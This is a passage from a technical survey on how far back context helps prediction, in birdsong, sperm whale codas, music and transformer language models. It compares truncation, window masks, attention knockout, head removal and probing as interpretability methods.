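3. Train a transformer on 7,779 recordings to predict the next category, and keep another 100 for testing. The recordings contain 59 syllables on average.
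4. Compute the loss on each test syllable with the full context and with only the last n syllables. Use only targets late enough in a recording to allow the same targets at every n.
5. Resample the differences in loss 10,000 times to get a confidence interval for their average, and find the smallest n at which the rise in perplexity is not significantly above 1%.

In birdsong, context improved the transformer's predictions up to eight syllables back. The transformer also received the bird's identity, so distant syllables couldn't improve its predictions merely by revealing which bird was singing. This removes one hidden variable of the kind that complicates the results on English.

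The figure depends partly on the amount of test data, which was slightly fewer than 5,000 targets. More targets would narrow the confidence intervals, so a rise just above 1% at eight or nine syllables might become significant, which would increase the figure. The figure could also be too high, because the transformer had trained on songs from their beginning and may have predicted badly from contexts that start in the middle.

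### Why finer categories shorten the context

When Morita and colleagues sorted the same syllables into 160 or 320 categories, the effective context fell to five syllables. To see how this can happen, suppose a finch sings syllable B slightly higher after A than after C, and usually continues with D after "A B" but with E after "C B". If one category covers both versions of B, a predictor needs the last two syllables to choose between D and E. If each version has its own category, the last syllable is enough, because its category depends on whether A or C came before it.

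Morita and colleagues also point to this acoustic variation but emphasise a different effect. With finer categories, the model also has to predict which version of a syllable comes next, which depends mostly on neighbouring syllables. That makes nearby context more important, but it can't by itself make distant context less useful to an ideal predictor, because distant context still helps just as much in predicting the broader category. The shortening must therefore come from the extra information in the recent labels, or from the model learning less well from fewer examples of each category.

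A human expert had used 5 to 14 labels per bird, while the network used 24 to 36. If the trend holds, the expert's labels would give an effective context longer than eight syllables.

### Eight syllables or twenty-four

In *Parallels in the sequential organization of birdsong and human speech*, Sainburg, Theilman and colleagues (2019) had already found signs of much longer structure in the song of the same species. They measured the mutual information between pairs of syllables at each distance. Small samples can make unrelated syllables look related, so they subtracted the value for shuffled sequences. At short distances the mutual information fell exponentially, as in the chain of As and Bs. At longer distances it fell more slowly, as a power law. In Bengalese finches, the shift from exponential to power-law decay came at about 24 syllables, or 2.6 seconds of song. At that rate, eight syllables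 take about 0.9 seconds.

Both results can be right, because the syllable 24 places back may be correlated with the next one and still add nothing to what the last eight already provide. The curve changes shape at 24 syllables, and at eight the remaining benefit of more context becomes too small to detect above a 1% margin, so neither number is a maximum range.

The studies also used different data. Sainburg and colleagues mainly analysed whole days of song joined end to end, about 12,000 syllables at a time. The slow decline was less clear within single bouts of singing, which are closer to the recordings that Morita and colleagues used. Some individual birds showed no slow decline at all, even with thousands of syllables.

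A behavioural experiment suggests that some dependencies extend beyond eight syllables. Warren and colleagues found that what a Bengalese finch sings after a certain syllable can depend on what followed that syllable the last time the bird sang it. Morita and colleagues cite this as support for their result, since it requires a memory of more than one or two syllables. But in Morita and colleagues' recordings, a syllable recurred after about 12 syllables on average, so the previous occurrence must often lie outside an eight-syllable window. If only a few kinds of syllable have this dependency, its effect could easily be too small to show in the average loss.

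### Canaries and the limits of Markov models

Before neural networks, researchers mostly used Markov models, which estimate separate probabilities for each context. With 37 categories and a context of eight syllables, there are about 3.5 trillion possible contexts, far more than any collection of recordings could cover. A Markov study of Bengalese finches by Katahira and colleagues compared contexts of one and two syllables and found that two were better. This showed that the dependency extends at least two syllables back, but not where it ends.

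Markowitz, Ivie and colleagues (2013), in *Long-range Order in Canary Song*, reduced the problem by letting the context length vary. A canary repeats one syllable for about a second before switching to another, and they treated each run of repeats, called a phrase, as a single unit. For each of six birds they built a prediction suffix tree, a Markov model that uses a longer context only where it improves predictions enough to justify the added complexity. They chose the best tree by testing candidates on songs that had not been used to fit them.

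The deepest branches of these trees went back four to seven phrases, or about five to ten seconds. One bird, for example, usually followed phrases B and D with K if it had sung T before them, but with J if it had sung U. Many phrases depended only on the one before. The two studies don't show that canaries have a longer memory than finches, because the canary figure is the longest dependency in each tree, while the finch figure of eight syllables is an average over all predictions.

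The measured depth also depends on the choice of unit. When Markowitz and colleagues combined phrases that regularly occur together into single units, the depth fell from 4–7 to 2–3, and the models' log-likelihood changed by less than 1%. They also checked whether subtle versions of a syllable could explain the long dependencies, as in the example of the two Bs. For the few syllables they examined, the acoustic differences between contexts were detectable but smaller than the ordinary variation within each context, so finer labels would probably not have removed these dependencies.

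More data can reveal deeper branches. *Automated annotation of birdsong with a neural network that segments spectrograms* reports trees for one canary built from 600 songs and from 1,764 songs. The larger set supported a branch five phrases deep that the smaller one did not, while several other branches stayed the same length. Those unchanged branches are better evidence of a real limit, because a lack of data is a less likely explanation for their length.

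Even a well-measured dependency in the song doesn't show how the bird produces it. Morita and colleagues conclude that finches probably keep track of up to eight earlier syllables, but the dependency might instead come from a slowly changing internal state that affects both earlier and later choices. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that chemical signals in the song areas of the brain could work this way. Recordings from neurons provide more direct evidence. Bouchard and Brainard found that when a Bengalese finch hears a syllable, the activity of neurons in a song-control area called HVC reflects how likely the preceding 7 to 10 syllables were. This is close to Morita and colleagues' estimate of eight, though these birds were listening rather than singing.

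### Whales and phone users

Researchers have since applied similar tests to sperm whales, which communicate in short patterns of clicks called codas. *WhaleLM* changed the models' training data and reported that predictions improved with up to eight previous codas in an exchange. *Exploring statistical relations between coda sequences of Dominica sperm whale pairs* found that up to ten preceding codas from one whale helped predict its partner's next coda.

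Other recordings give weaker support even for a context of two codas. In *Music of the Deep* (2026), adding the second-last coda to the last one lowered the loss by 0.090 bits (interval 0.020 to 0.143). A stricter test across four independent sources of recordings gave a p-value of 0.0625, which is the chance of four coin tosses all landing heads, so four sources may be too few to settle the question. *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026) notes that runs of the same coda could account for part of the gain.

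*Social Media Use is Predictable from App Sequences* (2024) describes models that predict social media use from the apps a person opened beforehand. The researchers trained a new model for each context length from 1 to 20 app sessions, and another for 50. An LSTM did best with 17 sessions and a transformer with 13, but most of the improvement came within the first three to ten. Neither did better with 50. Both were predicting the same behaviour, so at least one of the two best lengths must partly reflect the model rather than the behaviour.

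### Long context in melodies

In music, the benefit of a long context can be much larger. Kern, Heilbron and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical activity during naturalistic music listening reflects short-range predictions*, used several models to predict the next note in 19 classical pieces, each with a single melodic line. The Music Transformer was right 9.17% of the time with one note of context and 54.82% with 350. (Guessing among all 128 possible pitches would be right 0.8% of the time.)

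Simpler models stopped improving at much shorter context lengths. One uses three rules, including that melodies tend to move in small steps, and its accuracy never exceeded 20%. The others are versions of IDyOM, which counts how often each note has followed a given pattern of notes. Their accuracy levelled off with patterns of three to five notes.

One version of IDyOM can also use distant notes, because it learns entirely from the piece it is predicting. Even when it looks up patterns of only three notes, its counts can include music from hundreds of notes earlier. This version was right 57.9% of the time, slightly more often than the transformer, although the transformer had the lower average loss (1.81 nats against 2.00). A flat curve for pattern length therefore doesn't mean that distant music was useless. The transformer may also have gained much of its accuracy by picking up the patterns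 of the current piece.

*How Far Back Should a Transformer Look* (Fathi, 2026) investigated what long musical contexts provide. Fathi trained a separate small transformer for each context length, from 6 to 336 tokens, and scored them on the same targets. Each token gives the highest pitch sounding during a short time step. In the folk tunes, 16 tokens make up a bar of four beats, so 336 tokens cover 21 bars.

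| Music | Fall in loss from 6 to 336 tokens (bits) | Share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nottingham folk tunes | 0.986 | 71% |
| O'Neill's Irish tunes | 1.195 | 71% |
| MusicNet classical scores | 0.445 | 18% |
| MAESTRO piano performances | 0.296 | 9% |

Most of the long-range gain in the folk tunes came from copying. Predictions improved when an earlier occurrence of the last 16 tokens entered the context. Overwriting that occurrence removed the gain, while overwriting an equally long unrelated passage did not. A simple copying rule achieved 94% of the fall in loss. The dependency is real, but it comes partly from how the data represent the music, because the software wrote out each section marked with repeat signs again, note for note.

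Copying also required direct attention to the distant passage. In an earlier version of the model, both layers had equally long attention windows that together reached back 336 tokens. This version predicted repeats well up to about 168 tokens back, the length of one window, but much less well beyond that. Fathi fixed this by giving the first layer a short window, long enough to recognise the current pattern, and the second layer a window that covered the rest of the context.

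An earlier draft of the same study had concluded the opposite, that 16 tokens of context were enough. Its model predicted compressed codes instead of notes, and neighbouring codes overlapped, so the recent context already contained part of the next code. The model also averaged over all positions in the context, so it could not easily single out a distant passage.

### What listeners' brains responded to

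Kern and colleagues also tested whether listeners' brains respond as if they were using the same long context. They recorded magnetic brain activity from 35 people listening to the 19 pieces. They used the Music Transformer with different context lengths to compute each note's surprise, which is the model's loss on that note. They then measured how much the surprise values improved predictions of the brain signal, after accounting for loudness, repeated notes and other features of the sound.

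The surprise values matched the brain signal best when the transformer had about eight or nine notes of context. Longer contexts made the match worse, even though they improved the transformer's predictions of the music. Kern and colleagues found the same pattern in electrical recordings from 20 people listening to Bach. The effects were small. At best, the transformer's surprise values raised the correlation between predicted and recorded signals by 0.004, from about 0.13.

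The version of IDyOM that learned only from the current piece predicted the music most accurately but was the worst at predicting brain activity. A version trained on a large collection of other music was right only 27.3% of the time, yet it predicted brain activity about as well as the transformer. We therefore need separate evidence that a melody contains a dependency, that a model uses it, and that a listener uses it.

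The brain result doesn't show that listeners forget everything more than nine notes back. Kern and colleagues point out that the analysis detects only responses closely timed to individual notes, so it could miss slower effects of a piece's larger structure. The transformer may also use distant notes differently from a person. For example, if it copies a repeated passage, its surprise will be close to zero throughout the repeat, while a listener may still react to an unusual note the second time.

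*Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks* (2025) compared language models with brain scans of 219 people listening to spoken stories. The models predicted brain activity well only with windows of up to a few dozen words. The researchers argue that the brain adds new information to a running store of earlier context, whereas a language model processes a long stretch of text all at once. If so, the short window does not show that listeners ignore the earlier story.

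## Comparison with attention knockout, head removal and probing

Restricting the attention window can show that a transformer predicts worse without distant text or long attention links, but it can't show which links or heads are responsible. To find those, researchers block chosen attention links, remove whole heads or restrict the window of one head at a time. They also train probes, which are small classifiers or regressions that predict a property from the model's internal states without changing the model.

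### Blocking chosen links

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions and leaves the rest of the input in place. To test whether a prediction at position i depends on attending directly to a distant token at position j, an experimenter can proceed like this:

1. Run the model on the whole text and record the loss or accuracy at position i.
2. Choose the layers and heads in which to block the link.
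3. Run the model again. In those layers and heads, compute the attention scores as usual, but set the score between i and j to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions.
4. Compare the results, then repeat the test with randomly chosen links as a control.

A window mask knocks out every attention link beyond a certain distance, in every head of every layer. In a text of 5,000 tokens, a window of 1,000 tokens blocks about 8 million of the 12.5 million links in each head. To test only whether the last position attends directly to the distant text, the experimenter needs to block 4,000 links per head.

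This narrower test is more relevant to the claim about direct attention, because it keeps the indirect routes that a window mask also cuts. If accuracy still falls, the direct links contributed something that the indirect routes did not replace.

### Relay tokens

The open routes make a small effect hard to interpret. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* with models that answer questions about images. These models convert an image into tokens and process them in the same sequence as the words. Most did worse when the question came before the image than after it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, stating the question in both places closed the gap on one benchmark.

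To see what the answer depended on, they blocked attention from the last position, where the model answers, to the question, the image or a random stretch of text of the same size. They did this in all 36 layers that process the combined sequence, using 250 yes/no questions. The table gives the original accuracy and the change after each knockout.

| Links blocked from the last position | Question before image | Question after image |
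| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original accuracy) | 0.576 | 0.588 |
| To the question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| To the image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| To random text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

When the question came after the image, blocking the last position from attending to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. All the other positions could still attend to the question, including the punctuation and the instruction to answer yes or no that follow it. Abhinandan and colleagues call these relay tokens. They take up content from the question in earlier layers, and the last position then attends to them.

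If guessing is right half the time, the knockout also removed almost two-thirds of the model's original margin over chance, which was only 0.088.

The zero effect in the table is more misleading. With the question after the image, blocking the links to the image made no difference, but the model was almost certainly using the image. With the same prompt order, it answered 79% of questions correctly on a full benchmark, while a model that always answered "yes" was right about half the time. The question tokens come after the image and can attend to it, so they can carry information from the image to the last position.

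When the question comes before the image, the image tokens can carry information from it. Abhinandan and colleagues found that the image tokens' internal vectors changed when a question preceded them. With this order, blocking the direct links to the question had no measurable effect on accuracy, but this doesn't show that the model ignored the question.

Blocking the relays as well can reveal more of the dependence. When the question came first, extending the image knockout to every position after the question increased the drop in accuracy from 0.096 to 0.204. But the wider knockout also disrupts more of the network's other computations, and Abhinandan and colleagues treated the result only as supporting evidence.

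### Removing whole heads

Head removal sets a head's output to zero, which eliminates everything the head does at all distances. Removing a head that only helps to join the pieces of split words might change the loss a lot, even if the head never uses distant text, so the experimenter needs other evidence that a head handles long distances.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, selected heads by how much of a planted sentence each head appeared to copy. They placed the sentence in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked a question whose answer was that sentence. They counted a head as copying a token if the head's largest attention weight was on that token in the planted sentence when the model produced it. A head's retrieval score was the share of the sentence's tokens that it copied.

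Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every tested model's score on planted sentences to below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. In one example, the planted sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, but the masked model's answer was to go to the beach. The answer was still fluent, so the failure might not have shown up in a measure dominated by ordinary word prediction.

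The score counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that it can miss heads that retrieve information by meaning, for example when the answer paraphrases the text. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues ranked heads separately for eight tasks that involved extracting facts from company reports. Removing the top heads for one task also reduced performance on the others in the same model, which suggests that the tasks share heads. But when a task's top heads were widely important in one model, the same task's top heads were not always widely important in another.

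Head removal can also be implemented incorrectly. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes replacing all of a head's attention scores with a large negative constant so that its weights approach zero. Taken literally, this doesn't work, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Equal scores give equal weights, whether the scores are 0 or −10,000, so the head outputs the average of the value vectors instead of zero. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) avoids the problem by setting the head's output to zero.

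### Replacing a head's output

An experimenter can replace a head's output with its average over many texts instead of setting it to zero. The average keeps any constant part of the output that later layers depend on. Resampling replaces the output with the one the head produced on a different text.

The choice can decide whether a head seems important. Suppose a head passes on the name in a letter as a single number, 9 for Anna and 11 for Boris, and later layers predict "Anna" when the number is below 10 and "Boris" when it is above. In a letter to Anna, the results would be:

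| Replacement | Number passed on | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | Anna |
| Zero | 0 | Anna |
| Average | 10 | Undecided |
| Output from a letter to Boris | 11 | Boris |

Replacing the head's output with zero would make the head seem unimportant, even though the head supplies the name. Replacing the output with its average removes the information, but the average may be a value that no real text produces. Resampling uses a realistic value and shows clearly what the head passes on, but it also adds wrong information, so it overstates the harm of losing the head.

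Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, used resampling to choose which heads of a 1.7-billion-parameter model should keep full attention. They took a prompt containing the correct answer, such as a long number, and made a copy with a different number of the same length. They then ran the original prompt again with one head's output taken from the altered copy. If m is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the altered one, the head's importance is:

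importance = (m for the original − m after replacement) / (m for the original − m for the altered copy)

With invented values of 6 for the original, −6 for the altered copy and 3 after replacement, the importance is 3/12, or 0.25.

### When other heads compensate

Removing an important head may have little effect because other heads do similar work. When Wu and colleagues masked only the strongest retrieval heads, the remaining ones could still retrieve part of the planted sentence. When they masked more heads, the models made up answers more often. A researcher who tests heads one at a time could therefore conclude that none is necessary, even if the model fails when several are removed together.

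Later heads can also compensate within the same run by responding to the change. Tan and colleagues prevented this by fixing the outputs of all later attention layers at their original values. This measures a head's direct effect on the answer but misses heads that supply information to later heads. To find those, they replaced only what a head passed to the later heads they had already identified as important. On retrieval tasks, they stopped finding new contributions after about two rounds of this.

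A window test normally lets the rest of the model compensate for the missing long-range attention, because the aim is to measure how well the whole model can predict without it. Compensation is a problem when the claim is about what one head does during an ordinary run, because it hides part of that head's contribution.

Some effects are spread over too many heads for single-head tests to detect easily. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after three particular Latin words. They disabled the trigger by replacing its tokens' vectors with noise, then restored individual heads' outputs in the early layers where the model combines those words. No head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for only 20% to 25%.

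### A window for one head

Restricting a single head's window stops it from attending to distant tokens but still lets it attend to nearby ones, so it tests the effect of distant context more specifically than removing the head does. Some papers call this restriction "masking" a head, which can be confusing because the term can also mean removing the head. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), for example, uses "masked head" for a head with restricted context, not one whose output is zero.

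Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, developed a method for choosing which heads can do with a window:

1. Compute each head's output twice, once with full attention and once with only the first 128 and last 256 tokens.
2. Mix the two outputs as α × full + (1 − α) × windowed. Start with α = 1, which is ordinary full attention.
3. Hide ten sequences of 32 words in a long text and have the model repeat them at the end.
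4. Adjust only the α values, leaving the model's own weights fixed. Penalise any change in the model's final internal states on the hidden words, and add 0.05 times the sum of the α values as a further penalty. This pushes α towards zero wherever full attention makes little difference.
5. Keep full attention in the heads with the highest values and give the rest a window.

The hidden words were needed because the average loss on ordinary text is a poor indicator of which heads need distant tokens. Choosing heads by ordinary language-modelling loss or by their attention weights gave worse results.

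A long-context version of Llama-2-7B found planted facts about as well with full attention in only a quarter of its heads as with full attention in all of them. For Llama-3-8B, Xiao and colleagues kept full attention in half of the heads. The larger fraction could result from how Llama-3 groups its heads rather than from more heads using distant text. Each group of four heads shares the same keys and values, so the method has to treat the group as one. If the heads that need distant tokens were scattered at random, they would only have to make up 16% of all heads for half of the groups to contain at least one.

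Whether a head needs distant tokens can also change from one token to the next. Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, compared permanent windows with windows reassigned for each token. Each window covered 128 tokens, including the first 16 of the text. They counted a head as local for a given token if enough of its attention weight, such as 60%, fell inside the window.

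Up to 60% of the heads could be permanently restricted to local attention without harming performance. Choosing which heads to restrict separately for each token raised this to as much as 90%. The best choice required computing all the attention scores first, so this version is useful for analysis but doesn't save computation. When the prompt asked for a short description of language models, which required nothing from the long text before it, almost all heads outside the first layer were local.

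Restricting 85% of the heads in this way improved Qwen2-7B's average score on 16,000-token tasks by more than 15 points, another sign that distant text can interfere with a model's predictions.

The published estimates of how many heads need full attention vary widely:

| Measurement | Model | Share of heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied more than 10% of a planted sentence (Wu and colleagues) | Several | 3–6% |
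| Kept full attention, with similar retrieval (Xiao and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | 25% |
| Kept full attention, with similar retrieval (Xiao and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 50% of groups |
| Kept full attention permanently (Donhauser and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | about 40% |
| Kept full attention for a given token (Donhauser and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | about 10% |
| Kept full attention after retraining (Tan and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B | 12.5% |

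Most of these shares were enough to preserve performance on particular tasks, but smaller shares might also work. Tan and colleagues' figure is the least comparable because their other heads could still receive distant information. Those heads used linear attention, which stores information from all the earlier text in a fixed-size memory. Tan and colleagues also compared their model with one that used full attention in one layer out of four, and the two performed about equally well on long texts.

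*CoWindow Attention* (2026) describes a design that gives each head access to nearby tokens and its own stretch of distant ones. No head has full attention, but together the heads in a layer can attend directly to the entire preceding text. The number of full-attention heads in such a model is therefore zero, regardless of how much the model uses distant tokens.

The number of strong retrieval heads also depends on training. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that a model combining full-attention layers with layers limited to 2,048-token windows had fewer strong retrieval heads in its full-attention layers than comparable models did. Retrieval heads also began to develop earlier in models with shorter windows. These results agree with Cabannes and colleagues' finding that longer windows can harm retrieval.

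### Probing

A probe can test whether an internal state contains a particular distant fact:

1. Run the model on many texts and save the vector at one position in one layer.
2. Label each vector with the fact, such as whether the letter opened with "Dear Anna" or "Dear Boris".
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the vector, then test it on new texts.

If the probe succeeds, the experimenter should check that it isn't getting the name from nearby text. They can do this by truncating the letters and training a new probe on the resulting vectors. If the new probe performs no better than guessing, the information in the original vectors probably came from the distant text.

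Even when a probe can read information from an internal state, the model may not use that information for its prediction. Suppose the state consists of two numbers. The first encodes a name, and the model's prediction depends only on the second. A probe could read the name perfectly, but setting the first number to zero would not change the prediction. The name might be used at a later position, or it might be an unused by-product of training. A complex probe may also compute a property that the model never computed.

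A failed probe is also inconclusive. In the model that switched languages, Kulumba and colleagues used probes trained on natural English and French sentences. In much of the middle and later layers, these probes classified the state after the Latin words as English. Corrupting that state at any layer prevented the switch to French, so the state contained the necessary signal in a form the probes could not detect.

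### A test on nested brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) compares probing with attention knockout in the same models, small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets such as ( [ { } ] ). Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be many positions back. The data therefore contain long-range dependencies, and the researchers could compute the correct match at every position.

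The models had two layers with one attention head each. The basic task had 20 types of brackets, nested up to 10 deep, and four harder versions had up to 40 types and 18 levels. The main measure was long-distance accuracy, which is accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. The models scored at least 98.2% on the basic task and 99.8% on the harder versions.

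They trained probes to read two properties, depth and distance, from the final layer's internal states. Depth is the number of brackets still open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting, not in the sequence.

Depth was fairly easy to decode, with the probe explaining 71% to 89% of its variation in the harder versions. The evidence for distance is weaker, because predicted and true distances had a correlation of only 0.35 in a basic model. The probe preserved some of the order of the distances, but its errors were larger than if it had always predicted the average.

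To test whether the models needed this information, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions that the probes used. If h is the internal state and Ph is the part of it that lies along those directions, the new state is h − Ph. Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions. For distance, they compared the probe's directions with the same number of random ones in a basic model whose states had 64 dimensions:

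| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, probe's directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing up to eight of the probe's directions had almost no effect, while removing random directions caused substantial errors, so the final prediction seems to depend mostly on other parts of the state. With 16 or 32 directions, the losses from removing the probe's directions varied enormously between runs, so those averages are weaker evidence.

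Knocking out one attention link had a much larger effect. In the second layer, the models put more than 98% of their attention on the matching opening bracket. Knocking out this link reduced long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average across the harder versions, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

The remaining accuracy was almost exactly what guessing the bracket type would give. It was about 0.046 with 20 types (chance is 0.050), 0.033 with 30 (chance is 0.033), and 0.022 and 0.027 in the two versions with 40 (chance is 0.025). Unlike the vision-language model, these models evidently had no useful way to relay the missing information. A ten-token attention window would block the same link for every long-distance pair and should cause a similar collapse, but it wouldn't show that the missing link was the cause.

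Sharma and colleagues also located the step at which the bracket's type reaches the closing position. They changed the type of an opening bracket, which made the model predict the wrong closing bracket, and then restored the original internal state at the closing position. Restoring it just before the second layer's attention step corrected none of the predictions, while restoring it just after corrected all of them. The full recovery was inevitable, because no later step brings in information from other positions, but the failure to recover before that step shows that the closing position had not yet received the bracket's type.

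### Decoded directions and the attention routing

The models may still have used depth and distance to some extent, because the directions the probe decoded help determine where the models attend. Sharma and colleagues also removed these directions from the queries and keys of the second layer before recalculating its attention weights. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also caused a large drop.

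This result fits the small effect of removing the same directions from the internal states. The probes used states from the final layer, after both attention steps. If the researchers also removed the directions there, as their description suggests, the model had already found the matching bracket and no longer needed them, though they may have mattered earlier.

Keeping only the decoded directions in the queries and keys also harmed the attention pattern, so the calculation depends on other information too. Sharma and colleagues don't report a random control for this test. The result for 8 dimensions is the most convincing, since removing 32 of the 64 dimensions could disturb almost any attention pattern.

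### Subject-verb agreement and other solutions

Sharma and colleagues repeated the comparison with simple sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. Up to three phrases containing other nouns, some singular and some plural, separated the subject from the verb. Four models trained from different random starting weights were right 99.2% to 99.4% of the time.

Blocking the link from the verb position to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three models. The fourth model also carried the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the link was blocked in both layers. A knockout in the second layer alone would have underestimated how much this model relied on the subject.

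The subject's number could be decoded with at least 99% accuracy, and the model's predictions clearly depended on it. Sharma and colleagues say that these sentences also showed the gap between information that can be decoded and information that is necessary for prediction. But for this part they report probe scores and no test of removing the decoded directions, so the sentences are better evidence for the knockout result than for the gap.

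One of the additional bracket models had also learned to find the match in the first layer. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) found even larger differences among two-layer transformers they trained on nested brackets. Models with at least 97% accuracy had very different attention patterns, most of which did not single out the matching bracket.

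Wen and colleagues also proved that a transformer can solve the task with attention spread evenly over all positions. The contributions of the two brackets in a completed pair can cancel, leaving only information about the brackets still open. In such a model, blocking a random link could leave half of a pair uncancelled and might do as much harm as blocking the link to the matching bracket. The contrast between 0.967 and 0.014 therefore applies to models that have learned to concentrate their attention on the matching bracket, and may not hold for others that solve the task.

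Sharma and colleagues list two main limits of their study. They tested only models with two layers and one head per layer, and both of their tasks depend on retrieving a single token, which may favour a single strong attention link. If a prediction requires combining several facts, the information that can be decoded might overlap more with the information necessary for the prediction.

### Choosing between the methods

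In this table, a false positive overstates how important distant text, a link or a head is to the prediction, and a false negative understates it.

| Method | Intervention | Question answered | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | Delete distant tokens and rerun the model | Does the model predict worse without these tokens? | The model handles shortened input badly | Recent text contains the same information |
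| Window mask | Block all links beyond a set distance | Does the model need long attention links? | The mask hides an attention sink | Information travels through the layers in short steps |
| Attention knockout | Block chosen links | Does this position need to attend directly to those tokens? | The remaining attention weights change and disturb later layers | Relay tokens supply the information |
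| Head removal | Replace a head's output with zero, an average or a resampled value | Does the prediction depend on this head? | The head matters only for nearby text | Other heads compensate |
| Window for one head | Let the head attend only to nearby tokens and sinks | Does this head need direct access to distant tokens? | The window is too short for the head's local work | Other heads supply the distant information |
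| Probing | None | Can a probe read this fact from the internal state? | The information is present but the model doesn't use it | The information is in a form the probe can't read |
| Removing a probe's directions | Subtract those directions from the internal state | Do later steps need these directions? | The directions also contain other useful information | The model has already used the information |
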